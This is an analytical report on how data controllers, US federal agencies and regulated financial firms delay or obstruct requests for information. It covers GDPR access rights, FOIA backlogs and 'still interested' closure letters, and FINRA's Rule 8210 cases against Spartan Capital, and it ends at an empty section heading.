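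In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019), Mariano Di Martino and colleagues in Belgium used forged documents and public information to impersonate customers of 55 organizations. Fifteen of the organizations handed over complete files, which included financial transactions and location histories.

The researchers told the organizations about the weaknesses and checked 40 of them again two years later. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR "Right of Access" Policies* (2022) reports that 53% of the organizations that had been vulnerable had not fixed the problem. Of those that had passed the first time, 27% had changed their checks in ways that may have weakened them. The sample is small and the results are several years old, but they cast doubt on the idea that organizations will learn from experience to check identity well, since these organizations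 had been privately warned.

The experiments justify identity checks, but not every kind. An impostor can forge a passport scan, and a company that has never seen the real passport has nothing to compare it with. The company must also protect the scans it collects. Earlier work that Asghari and colleagues cite found that procedures for verifying requesters can create security risks. If the requester has an account, asking her to log in is usually safer and less trouble. An organization without accounts can write to the address already in its records.

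Fear of impostors also doesn't justify most partial answers. Once a company has verified the requester's identity, leaving out half her file does not make that check more reliable. A company could reasonably withhold a few especially dangerous items, such as passwords, in case its check failed, but that would not explain why Microsoft's reply contained no account data.

### Requests made for money

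Some people request their data hoping the company will refuse. The GDPR allows compensation for harm, including distress, whether the harm comes from misuse of the data or from a refused access request. A person can therefore sign up with many companies, request their personal data from each, and demand compensation from those that handle the request badly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this "GDPR hopping".

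The EU's highest court ruled on such a case on 19 March 2026. A man living in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in the German town of Arnsberg, and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he had done the same to many other companies. The man maintained that his request was legitimate and claimed at least €1,000. The local court asked the EU court whether a first request could ever count as excessive, since the law gives repeated requests as its example of excessive ones.

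A request for personal data can be abusive, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). The organisation that received the request must show that the person made it to create a claim for compensation, rather than to find out how the organisation was using the data and whether that was lawful. Courts should consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon afterwards they requested access, and how they behaved. A public record of many requests followed by claims can count against them. To get compensation, the person must also prove actual harm, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause.

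The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen considers this a strict test that few respondents will meet. That seems right, because most requesters have no record of earlier claims that a company could find. The Arnsberg court still had to apply the test to the man's conduct.

The ruling protects small firms from people who request their own data in order to sue over a refusal, but firms could already avoid such suits fairly cheaply by answering on time. An optician can usually answer a newsletter subscriber with a name, an email address and a standard explanation, which leaves no refusal to sue over. The scheme pays only when firms are slow, careless or unwilling to answer. However, a business where no one understands the law may have to pay a lawyer to handle even a simple request.

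### Requests made to gather evidence

Other requesters already have a grievance and want proof, such as a worker challenging a dismissal or a tenant challenging a rent increase. Respondents complain that these people are using privacy law to get documents for an unrelated dispute. A broad request can require an employer to search years of email for a worker's name and black out her colleagues' details. It may also give her material that would have been harder to get through the ordinary rules of a lawsuit.

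The Court of Justice has been less sympathetic to this complaint. In a 2023 case, a German patient wanted his dental records because he suspected mistakes in his treatment. The Court held that the dentist owed him a free first copy whatever his reason for asking. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that the Brillen Rottler judgment must be read together with earlier rulings like this one. The two rulings are compatible because the patient had a grievance before he asked for his records, whereas the newsletter subscriber could have one only if the company mishandled his request.

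Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used access requests in much the same way. Six Uber drivers sought their data and an explanation of how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The drivers were in a labor dispute, and the companies held nearly all the evidence about how the software had treated them.

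### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. It would let the recipient of an access request treat it as excessive if the person making it abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An explanatory recital would also count "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but it did not carry out a full impact assessment.

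Commentators disagree about how much this would change. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the respondent would still have to show abuse, but the recital would require proof only to a "reasonable level". In Verfassungsblog, Mahieu finds the main clause ambiguous. It could merely restate the existing ban on abuse, or it could make every purpose other than data protection abusive. He thinks a test of motive is unworkable in any case, because a company cannot know a requester's real motive, and she can say that she is concerned about her data.

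His objection to the ban on broad requests is stronger. A person who doesn't know what data a company holds can't specify which parts she needs. If she has to name the records, the company can leave out any she doesn't know about. Facebook could then make its argument against Schrems much more easily.

Mahieu also traces the Commission's language to submissions from three trade groups, representing digital marketers, German property owners and game developers. The property owners had complained that tenants used access requests to seek rent reductions, and wanted the power to reject generic requests. The similar wording shows whom the Commission listened to, though the complaints may still be true. The Commission's call for evidence had not mentioned limiting access rights, so people who rely on those rights had less reason to respond.

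Turki reports a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to four past workplace cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. The study concludes that workers would have had to write narrower requests, contest refusals or hire lawyers to obtain the same information. This is a prediction by researchers working for a trade union body, and a court might read the new clause narrowly. Even so, the recipient of a request decides first whether it is abusive, and a worker who cannot afford to challenge that decision gets nothing. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) likewise objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests merely by claiming abuse.

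National governments have moved some way toward the critics. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft dated 21 May, has a recital that appears to no longer include the test of purpose, the lighter burden of proof or the ban on broad requests. The draft instead requires the respondent to demonstrate that the requester had an "abusive intention" and to give the requester its reasons. Its examples of abuse include provoking a refusal in order to obtain compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

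The May draft also adds the example of a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". This may target people who flood an opponent with requests during a trial. But an employer could also try to use it against a dismissed worker looking for evidence, and she would then have to argue about her motives before seeing her file.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. In June, Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that a draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee would delete several of the Commission's proposed relaxations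 of the GDPR. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy by October, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until a final text becomes law, respondents remain bound by the existing Article 12 and the Court's reading of it.

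## Freedom of information requests to US federal agencies

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. Requesters do not have to be citizens or give a reason. Agencies can withhold only what falls under nine exemptions, which protect interests such as national security, personal privacy and police methods. Agencies must also publish yearly counts of the requests they receive, complete and still have pending, so outsiders know far more about their delays than about private companies' delays.

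### From request to lawsuit

An agency has 20 working days to make what the law calls a "determination". It can take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as having to collect records from several field offices. It can pause the deadline once to ask the requester for information, and again if it needs to settle a question about fees. A requester who disagrees with the determination appeals to the agency itself, which has another 20 working days to decide. After that, she can sue in federal court.

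If the agency misses its first deadline, the requester can sue at once without appealing first. But courts have dismissed suits filed before the deadline, even when the deadline then passed without an answer, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA litigation.

These deadlines depend on what counts as a determination. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued the Federal Election Commission in 2011 over a late reply. The commission argued that an agency could meet the 20-day deadline by promising to release whatever turned out not to be exempt. On that reading, CREW could not sue because it had not appealed, even though the commission had not yet made a decision that CREW could appeal.

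The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *CREW v. FEC* (2013). To make a determination, an agency must gather and review the records, then tell the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why, and that she can appeal. It does not have to hand over the records within the 20 days, but it must do so promptly afterward, which the court took to mean days or a few weeks in a typical case, not months or years.

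An agency that misses the deadline still faces few consequences. It loses the right to charge some fees, and the requester may sue, but a judge can allow more time if the circumstances are exceptional and the agency is working diligently. No official is fined. A requester who cannot afford a lawyer can do little to enforce the deadline.

Requesters who can afford to sue are doing so more often. The news outlet NOTUS found more than 1,000 FOIA lawsuits in the first 15 months of Donald Trump's second term, compared with 591 in the same period of Joe Biden's presidency. In the few lawsuits NOTUS read, groups were increasingly suing because an agency had not even acknowledged their request in time.

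### A growing backlog

The federal government received a record 1,707,197 requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Agencies also processed a record 1,635,055 requests. But the backlog of requests past their legal deadline rose 27% to 339,671, while FOIA staff fell 14% to the equivalent of about 4,823 full-time employees.

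The backlog grew by 72,615 requests, almost exactly the difference between the number agencies received and the number they finished. The 805 employees that agencies lost could have closed that gap. In 2024 agencies finished about 266 requests per employee, and at that rate the lost staff would have handled some 214,000 more. This estimate is crude, because the number of requests an employee can finish depends on the kind of request. The Department of Homeland Security receives 60% of all requests, and an immigration file takes much less work than ten years of an official's email.

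Requests that agencies class as simple took an average of 49 days. About half of the requests agencies finished never reached a decision about what to release. In the largest group of these, 30% of the total, the agency found no records, and agencies rejected another 8% as improper. Agencies released everything requested in fewer than one in ten cases. People appealed far more often, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652.

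### Letters that close a request

An agency can shrink its backlog without finding any records. It writes to people who have waited for years, asks whether they are still interested, and closes the requests of those who do not reply. The practice has a sensible purpose, since some requesters have changed jobs, finished the project they needed the records for, or died. But it also closes the requests of people who moved or missed an email, and the agency's own delay makes both more likely.

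The National Security Archive (2021), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, reported receiving 84 "still interested" letters in about 16 months. Seventeen of them gave it less time to reply than the 30 days that the Justice Department recommends as a minimum. In January 2020, the Defense Department sent one about a request the Archive had made in September 2006, and allowed seven days for a reply. Another letter took more than five weeks to arrive by post, which left the Archive four days to reply.

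The National Security Archive's latest audit (2026) covers another kind of letter, in which an agency asks the requester to clarify or narrow the request. The Archive recorded 26 such letters in 2024 and 2025 that it considered unreasonable. In 18 of them, the agency also threatened to close the request if the Archive missed the deadline. The Energy Department sent the most threats. It set deadlines of three to seven days, and two of those periods included federal holidays.

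One of the Energy Department's letters concerned a request for the military's annual greenhouse gas inventories from 2009 to 2023. The department had found 92,823 pages that might match. It told the Archive that anything over 5,000 pages "requires the requester to narrow the scope" and that it would consider the request "voluntarily withdrawn" if the Archive did not reply within three business days.

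The department had some reason to ask the Archive to narrow its request. Fifteen annual reports should not run to more than 6,000 pages each, so the search had probably included drafts, spreadsheets or correspondence that the Archive did not want. They might have agreed to exclude most of these in a phone call. But the law does not require requesters to narrow a request that exceeds 5,000 pages. That threshold affects fees. An agency that has missed its deadline can charge for a larger request only if it has tried to discuss the scope with the requester, making at least three good-faith attempts if necessary. The rule protects requesters from unexpected bills, but the department used it as a reason to close their requests.

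Other agencies asked for details that an outsider would struggle to know. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Air Force wanted the titles of documents, and the State Department wanted the laws that applied to the subject. The Archive says its requests already named the dates, the kinds of record, and an office or official to start with. It also objects that the agencies asked these questions after their searches had begun, when they should have known what they were looking for.

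The audit shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. The Archive examined only its own requests, which tend to be large, historical and about national security, and it judged for itself which letters were unreasonable. It is also an experienced requester and knows it can refuse to narrow a request, while a newcomer who received the same letter might give up.

Official figures do not show how many requests agencies close through "still interested" letters, because agencies do not have to report that number. Agencies can also record these closures as withdrawn requests. They recorded 1.77% of finished requests in 2025, or about 29,000, as withdrawn, but the figure does not show how many of those requesters had decided to withdraw. *People are requesting more government records than ever* (Massoglia, 2026) reports that agencies are sending more of these letters and often close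 the case within days, but it gives no count either.

### The Energy Department's notice

In August 2025 the Department of Energy published its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) “Still Interested” Inquiry* (2025) in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The notice asked requesters whether they were still interested in any open request made to the department's headquarters before October 2024, apart from those already in litigation. They had 30 days to object before the department might close their files. Excluding weekends and Labor Day, that was 20 working days, ten fewer than the minimum the Archive cites from Justice Department guidance.

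The department counted a reply only if it was sent to one designated email address and included the request's control number. It also emailed the addresses it had on file, but warned that a reply sent anywhere other than the designated address might not keep the request open. Someone who replied that they still wanted the records could therefore have their request closed for omitting the control number.

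The department explained that requests had more than tripled in four years and that it was "inundated" by vexatious requesters and bots, who seldom answer its questions. The notice was a poor filter for bots because a program can email the right control number in a second, while a historian who filed in 2019 may have to search an old inbox for it.

The Archive had 93 requests at stake, some of them more than ten years old. Both the Archive and the watchdog group American Oversight said thousands of requests were threatened. That looks too high, because the whole department had 1,629 overdue requests at the end of September 2024, including some at field offices that the notice exempted. This count excludes requests filed that September, which were not yet overdue, but they could hardly have added thousands.

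The Department of Energy's *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Officer Report* (2026) credits the notice and its emails with closing "many older requests", but doesn't say how many of the requesters had confirmed they were no longer interested. The deadline fell about two weeks before the end of the fiscal year, in time for those closures to improve the annual count. In 2021 the Archive had suspected other agencies of timing their letters that way. The department gives a more ordinary explanation. It says its lawyers took over the FOIA program in May 2025 and found no plan for reducing the backlog. Despite the closures, the backlog rose to 2,277 requests.

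American Oversight sued in early September 2025. A coalition letter, POGO's *Energy Department’s “still interested” policy violates FOIA and OIP’s guidance* (2025), made a similar case to the Justice Department office that advises agencies on the law. After the suit began, the Energy Department promised to keep processing American Oversight's own requests and argued that the group had nothing left to sue about. If that argument had worked, an agency could have kept processing requests from people who sued and closed everyone else's.

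Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected it and struck down the notice on 5 August 2026. According to American Oversight (2026), she held that the department had exceeded its authority and that FOIA does not let an agency impose extra conditions because the agency is late. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes the judge on whether the law allows an agency to close a request because a letter went unanswered: "If anything, the plain text of FOIA suggests the opposite."

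The ruling came almost eleven months after the deadline in the notice. To benefit from it, requesters whose files the department had already closed would have to hear about the case, and those who missed the notice in the Federal Register may well miss a court opinion too. A decision by one trial judge also doesn't bind other judges. Harper reports that the Defense Department still sends "still interested" letters every year, and she advises people to cite the ruling when they appeal. The US Agency for International Development had published a nearly identical notice in September 2025, for requests made before Trump's second inauguration. After winning its case, American Oversight demanded that the agency withdraw that notice and reopen any files it had closed.

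### Five hundred pages a month

The FBI keeps large requests open but answers them slowly. Its policy is to review 500 pages a month for exempt material and release what remains, so the requester may receive far fewer.

Nina Seavey, a documentary filmmaker, asked for records on the surveillance of antiwar activists in the 1960s and 1970s, and the FBI found about 102,000 pages that might match. At the FBI's rate of 500 pages a month, the request would have taken 17 years. Seavey asked for 5,000 a month, which would have taken less than two years. In *Seavey v. Department of Justice* (2017), Judge Gladys Kessler ordered at least 2,850 pages a month, enough to finish in three years. She was not persuaded that the FBI's administrative convenience justified a 17-year wait. At 500 pages a month, the greenhouse gas request would have taken more than 15 years.

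The FBI defends the policy as a way of dividing its staff's time among requesters. Suppose a team can review 5,000 pages a month and has one request for 45,000 pages and nine for 500 each. If the large request comes first, the other nine people wait nine months. With a limit of 500 pages a month per request, all nine get their answers in the first month.

After that first month, however, the limit stops helping anyone. If no new requests arrive, the team could process 5,000 pages a month but processes only 500, so the large request takes seven and a half years. Without the limit, the team would finish it in another nine months. The FBI does keep receiving new requests, so its staff are not idle. But a fixed page limit does not adjust to the length of the queue, the size of the staff or the importance of the records. It also pressures requesters to ask for less.

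Most judges have accepted the FBI's defense. Earlier in 2017, the D.C. Circuit had found the policy reasonable in a dispute about copying fees because it helps the FBI answer more people. Kessler's colleagues on the Washington trial court have generally followed that reasoning, as in *Colbert v. FBI* (2018). In 2021, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a judgment that kept the 500-page rate for a prisoner with a very large request. FOIA requires agencies to release records promptly but sets no monthly minimum, and judges are reluctant to manage an agency's queue.

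Courts are more willing to order faster processing when the records are urgent. In 2019 a New York judge ordered the State and Defense Departments to each process 5,000 pages a month of records about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Requesters can still cite *Seavey* to show that a court can order a faster rate, but they cannot count on getting one.

### Shortage and strategy

The staffing figures support the agencies' claim that they are overwhelmed. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes, compares 25 agencies. The backlog grew at 19 of the 20 that lost FOIA staff, but at only two of the five that kept or added staff.

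| Agency | Change in FOIA staff | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −54% | +84% |
| Treasury | −39% | −0.4% |
| Veterans Affairs | −36% | +131% |
| Homeland Security | −30% | +19% |
| Energy | −12% | +40% |
| Defense | −1% | +42% |
| Small Business Administration | +51% | −73% |

The size of an agency's staff cut is a poor predictor of how much its backlog grows, though. The Treasury lost more than a third of its staff and its backlog did not grow, while the Defense Department lost almost no staff and its backlog grew by 42%. Harder requests, better software or a greater readiness to close files could each explain part of the difference.

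Federal FOIA staff describe a failing system. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) draws on a survey of 193 current and recent federal FOIA workers in early 2026. Two-thirds were moderately or extremely concerned about the volume of requests. One wrote, "We are drowning", and another said their agency now tells every requester to expect a 12-month wait. Another respondent reported taking leave to catch up on cases. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through a professional association, and few people would admit to stalling in a survey, but someone who uses their own leave to answer requests is not trying to obstruct them.

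These workers also complained about mass requests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands in 2024, sometimes several a minute, according to CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). Metric Media, a network of more than a thousand websites filled with automatically generated articles, has also sent thousands of public records requests. The Department of Energy reports that AI lets one person submit more than 150 requests within minutes. Some requests are nonsense, such as one consisting of the word "hello", but someone still has to log and close them.

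It is harder to say how much of the backlog AI-written requests cause. In the survey, 46% of the workers believed they had received requests written by AI, and half did not know whether they had. Of those who believed they had, 58% said these made up a tenth or less of the requests they receive. They judged by odd wording and by requests arriving seconds apart, though an ordinary script can also send requests that quickly. The burden probably falls heavily on a few offices. NOTUS reports that Roman Jankowski, who belonged to the Heritage group that sent the thousands of requests, now runs FOIA at the Department of Homeland Security, which has half of the government's backlog.

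The government created much of the shortage. In *CREW v. CDC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts that on 1 April 2025 the administration put every employee who answered FOIA requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, on leave. It also closed their office, leaving the work to the office of the health secretary. CREW had sent the agency five urgent requests that same day. One surveyed worker at another agency said it had laid off the team that took in requests, and that the worker had not received one since.

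Agencies now cite staff cuts in court as a reason for delay. The Washington Post found at least 26 such cases, according to NOTUS. Court records also showed that the Arizona division of the Bureau of Land Management had one person handling all its requests. A records officer in that position is not deliberately delaying requests. The officials who cut the staff could have foreseen the delays, but no public document shows that they made the cuts to keep records secret. They were shrinking the whole federal workforce, so indifference to the delays would explain the cuts just as well as a wish for secrecy would.

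The evidence of pressure is better in particular cases. The office of the director of national intelligence fired two FOIA employees over the release of a declassified memo that contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuelan gangs. An official told NOTUS that the usual procedure had not been followed and that no political pressure was involved. Another agency estimated that producing one political appointee's calendar would take three to five years. The advocate who requested it called this "a very conscious decision to slow-walk", though he was guessing at the motive. Comparing waiting times for similar requests, as Roberts did in Canada, would test such suspicions, but the annual figures do not show who asked for what.

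The plainest admission of intent to evade FOIA comes from David Morens, a former senior official at the National Institutes of Health, who boasted in writing that he had "learned from our foia lady here how to make emails disappear". Harper reports that he pleaded guilty in 2026 to conspiring to obstruct FOIA. She argues that prosecuting individuals will not fix the system, and suggests fining the heads of agencies whose FOIA offices fail.

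A lack of staff also cannot explain everything the agencies did. It explains why the Energy Department took years to answer, but not why it gave the Archive three days to reply. Allowing 30 days would have added no work, since no one has to work on a file while waiting for the requester. A lack of staff doesn't explain why replies had to go to a single email address and include a control number, either. An office that only wanted to find out who had lost interest could have accepted any reply that identified the request.

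Judges do not have to accept a shortage of resources as an excuse for delay. In a 2026 case summarized by the blog FOIA Advisor (2026), the Department of Homeland Security stopped following a court-ordered release schedule during a partial government shutdown. A federal court in New York ruled that the shutdown did not justify the pause, because the Justice Department's own contingency plan required agencies to continue court-ordered work. The department had also paused the releases without asking the court.

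## Late and incomplete answers to financial regulators

When a data broker or a federal agency fails to answer, the requester usually has to ask someone else to punish it, but a financial regulator can punish a firm directly and may be able to put it out of business. Firms therefore have a strong reason to answer on time, but some still answer late and piecemeal. Spartan Capital Securities, a small New York broker, took up to nine months to answer questions about its chief executive's investment funds. Deutsche Bank took more than two years to produce recordings of its traders' phone calls.

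### Rules 8210 and 9552

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit body that regulates American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, hears appeals from its decisions. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas because it is a private body, but its Rule 8210 requires member firms and the people who work for them to hand over records and testify when it investigates. *Mr. Worldwide*, by the law firm Gray Reed, notes that the rule covers records a broker makes or keeps about its business, including those the law does not require it to keep.

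If a firm or person does not answer, FINRA can send a notice under Rule 9552 that lists what is missing and warns of suspension unless the recipient complies within 21 days. The recipient can prevent the suspension by producing the records, or delay it by requesting a hearing. If a suspended person still does not comply, the suspension eventually becomes an automatic bar from the industry.

FINRA carries out this threat regularly. FINRA's (2026) disciplinary report for June lists one firm and seven people it suspended under the rule in April, and four people it barred.

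### Spartan Capital in 2021

Spartan had about 5,000 customer accounts, fewer than 150 brokers and revenue of $25 million to $30 million in 2020, according to an appeal decision in an earlier case, FINRA (2024). It had gone through six chief compliance officers in nearly six years. Its chief executive and owner, John Lowry, set up the Atlas Funds in 2020 to buy shares in companies that were expected to go public. Spartan raised more than $60 million by selling stakes in the funds to its customers. It had not filed the required offering documents, so FINRA knew very little about the funds when it began investigating them in January 2021.

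According to FINRA's *Extended Hearing Panel Decision* (2026), FINRA first asked for documents informally, on 19 March and 6 April 2021, to find out who had invested, where the funds kept their money and whether they had really bought the shares. Kim Monchik, Spartan's chief administrative officer, handled the answers. She later said that most of the documents were part of the firm's books, but she needed more time, and FINRA extended the deadlines to 3 May and then to 19 May.

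Monchik sent some documents on 1 June. Two days later FINRA made its first demand under Rule 8210, because 15 of the 19 items in its first letter and five of the six in its second were still wholly or partly unanswered. She promised to reply before the new deadline of 17 June but sent nothing until 21 June. In her letter she described a list of bank accounts and proof of the share purchases as "attached", but she had attached neither. She also sent the funds' general ledger without the password needed to open it.

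FINRA wrote back on 23 June with a list of the gaps. Monchik replied that she was waiting for information from counsel and would finish the next day, but she did not. FINRA sent a second demand on 25 June, and she began to answer it two weeks after its deadline. On 11 August a senior FINRA employee went through the remaining items with her by phone and emailed her the list. On 23 August FINRA sent a third demand, marked "3rd & FINAL ATTEMPT", and she missed that deadline too.

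On 4 October FINRA gave notice that it would suspend Spartan on 28 October. The firm sent most of the missing documents on 27 October and asked for a hearing, which put the suspension on hold. Spartan finished answering on 26 November. The last items included a list of Lowry's approved private securities deals. Spartan had said it kept no such list, and its lawyer had argued the rule did not require it to create one, but Monchik had known the information since April.

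### Five suspension notices

FINRA had to threaten suspension four more times over the next two years. It addressed some of the demands to Lowry personally. One set concerned Spartan's net capital, the financial cushion a broker must hold.

| Demand | First Rule 8210 letter | Suspension notice | Full answer | Days from letter to notice | Days from notice to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spartan, Atlas Funds | 3 June 2021 | 4 October 2021 | 26 November 2021 | 123 | 53 |
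| Spartan, net capital | 2 February 2022 | 14 June 2022 | 8 August 2022 | 132 | 55 |
| Lowry, Atlas Funds | 6 May 2022 | 14 July 2022 | 4 September 2022 | 69 | 52 |
| Spartan, Atlas Funds | 18 January 2023 | 1 August 2023 | 7 August 2023 | 195 | 6 |
| Lowry, Atlas Funds | 18 January 2023 | 1 August 2023 | 13 October 2023 | 195 | 73 |

The net capital demand gives the best evidence that the firm could have answered sooner. Spartan produced nothing for more than four months. In May 2022 Monchik told FINRA that supporting documents "were uploaded", but none had been. On 7 July, the day before the suspension was to begin, she sent most of what FINRA had demanded. She later testified that several of these records had been easy to get all along.

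The August 2023 notice to the firm is weaker evidence. The panel found that Spartan had substantially complied by May, and the firm said some of the account statements FINRA listed as missing had never existed.

FINRA got the documents by sending the notices, but the firm did not change its behavior. Spartan or Lowry requested a hearing four times, each time one to three days before a suspension was due to start. Each request gained them another 30 to 50 days. FINRA dropped each proceeding once the answer was complete, and no suspension ever took effect. After the first notice, Lowry did not discuss with his compliance staff how to prevent another one.

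FINRA also weakened its own deadlines. In early 2023 it extended one deadline to 15 February on the understanding that there would be no more extensions, and then granted another. In April it was still receiving empty folders, along with a spreadsheet in which 11 of the 16 tabs for share offerings were blank.

### Excuses and intent

Lowry argued that he had reasonably delegated the work. Monchik argued that FINRA had addressed its demands to Spartan or to Lowry, never to her. If the panel had accepted both arguments, neither would have been liable. The panel held that a person who receives a demand cannot pass the duty to anyone else, even a lawyer, and that someone who takes on the job of answering is liable as well.

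After the hearing, Monchik and Lowry also cited a typing error as a defense. In June 2021 Monchik had told FINRA that the list of bank accounts was in her answer to item 2, but they said she had meant item 12. If so, FINRA had held the list since 1 June. She had not mentioned this in her testimony, and the panel found the record inconclusive. The error may well have been genuine, but it would explain only one missing item.

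The panel accepted several other excuses in part. Monchik had tried in good faith to get forms from a bank, an outside accounting firm had never finished some of the ledgers FINRA wanted, and some uploads had failed for technical reasons. She had also worked long hours, and she and Lowry said she faced more than 180 open request items. But none of this explained why she had not sent records already in the firm's files.

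FINRA knew that Spartan was struggling, and in 2020 it had put the firm in a program meant to cut duplicate requests from FINRA departments and given it a coordinator. Monchik said the coordinator had let her wait until the firm filed its annual audit before answering the net capital demand. The panel found that in late March 2022 she had reasonably believed she had a short extension, but not an open-ended one. The examiner kept asking her for the documents in April and May, and her replies after mid-April did not mention the extension.

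Monchik blamed the missed deadlines on a lack of people and resources, while Lowry testified that he thought the firm had enough staff. If she was right, the owner left the firm short of staff and resources after repeated warnings. There is also some reason to suspect worse than a shortage, because the two people answering FINRA's questions also ran the business it was investigating. Lowry owned the company that sold shares to the funds at a markup, and Monchik was the funds' vice president.

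The panel did not have to decide whether they had meant to obstruct FINRA, because a Rule 8210 violation does not require "scienter", the legal term for a guilty state of mind. The panel considered their state of mind only when choosing penalties, and called the conduct of both "reckless". That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Monchik sent some answers after business hours and apologized several times, which does not look like a plan to hide the funds, but after the second or third notice both knew what would happen if nothing changed.

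### The penalties so far

In March 2026 the panel fined Monchik and Lowry $20,000 each and suspended both from the industry for two years, the most that FINRA's guidelines recommend for late answers. It fined Lowry another $30,000 for failing to supervise and suspended him from management roles for the same two years. Spartan had settled separately; it agreed to hire an independent consultant and was not suspended.

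Lowry and Monchik appealed within FINRA on 22 April 2026, which put the penalties on hold. FINRA had meanwhile filed a separate complaint alleging that they and the firm had defrauded customers, which it has not yet proved. In June, one day before the first conference in that case, their lawyer asked to postpone it by at least two weeks. The hearing officer refused. In FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion for Adjournment of Initial Pre-Hearing Conference* (2026), she wrote of a concern that they were "simply seeking to delay and impede" the case. She also noted that both were still in the securities business, more than five years after FINRA's first letter about the Atlas Funds.

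One of Spartan's brokers fared much worse under the same rules. FINRA's *Hearing Panel Decision* (2026) concerns Sebastian Bongiovanni, whom FINRA was investigating over a mortgage application and cash deposits. He answered some requests, but not the last two. His son died in January 2024, and by March he no longer had a lawyer. FINRA refused his request for 60 more days but held off acting until the end of April. His suspension took effect on 28 May. Within hours he asked for a hearing, explaining that he had thought a lawyer was requesting one for him. FINRA barred him that August. It later withdrew the bar, but a panel barred him again in May 2026.

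Bongiovanni had a year to produce his records, so the late email was not the only reason he was barred. Still, Spartan avoided suspension by requesting hearings just before the deadline, while Bongiovanni was suspended because he made his request just after it. A procedure that protects people from unfair suspensions works best for those who have a lawyer tracking deadlines.

### Deutsche Bank and the FCA

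In April 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Deutsche Bank £227 million. The bank's traders had manipulated LIBOR and EURIBOR, benchmark interest rates that determined payments on loans, mortgages and derivatives worldwide. According to the FCA's *Deutsche Bank fined £227 million by Financial Conduct Authority*, the fine was so large because the bank had also misled the regulator.

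The bank took more than two years to find and produce all the phone recordings the FCA had requested. It had poor systems for recording calls and for identifying which trader was responsible for which trades. The FCA's *Information on fines for lack of voice recording compliance* (2022) explains that the inadequate system for recovering calls contributed to a finding that the bank had poor management and controls. The FCA could therefore penalize the bank for inadequate systems without showing that anyone had wanted to hide the calls.

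The FCA had also ordered the bank to preserve its records, but the bank destroyed 482 tapes of phone calls. The regulator accepted that this was an error. Even an accidental loss like this is worse for an investigator than a long delay, because no deadline or penalty can recover the tapes.

The bank's other failures went beyond friction. It did not disclose to the FCA a report commissioned by BaFin, the German financial regulator, and falsely claimed that BaFin had forbidden it to share the report. The law firm RPC's *Attest in haste, repent at leisure* says that when the FCA planned to investigate the non-disclosure, a senior manager told the FCA's director of enforcement that this was unnecessary and inappropriate. Another law firm, Kingsley Napley (2015), adds that the bank never explicitly corrected the false information.

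The bank also gave the FCA a formal statement that its controls over LIBOR were adequate, when it had no controls specific to the benchmark. The person who drafted the statement knew it was false, and Kingsley Napley reports that the FCA faulted senior managers for not giving the statement proper consideration. The Independent's *Deutsche Bank tops table of wrongdoers with $2.5bn Libor fines* reports that the FCA accused senior bankers of "recklessness" over the BaFin claim, the same word the FINRA panel later used about Lowry and Monchik.

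### Where friction becomes deception

If a firm sends an investigator an empty folder, this friction delays her, but she knows that she has to ask again. If the firm falsely tells her that a foreign regulator has forbidden disclosure, she may end the investigation without noticing the deception.

Monchik's statements fall close to the line between delay and deception. The panel found that she had falsely claimed to have uploaded documents, but FINRA charged her only with answering late. Her false claims gained her days or weeks at most, and they were easy to catch because FINRA staff could see that the files were missing.

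The case of the broker Canaccord Genuity plainly involved deception. According to FINRA's May report (2026), a compliance officer there faked evidence that staff had reviewed reports of suspicious trading and sent it in reply to Rule 8210 requests. The firm had already caught her making false certifications on other filings but had left her in charge of answering regulators. Canaccord paid a $20 million fine, which also covered years of unreviewed reports and many other failings.

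FINRA penalizes late answers less severely than refusals. The same report describes a broker who sent part of what FINRA wanted, said he would send no more, and accepted a permanent bar. Lowry and Monchik, who eventually sent everything they could, were suspended for two years. The difference makes sense because it gives a firm that is already late a reason to keep answering. But it also means a firm with something to hide is better off stalling than refusing.

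### A discount for settling

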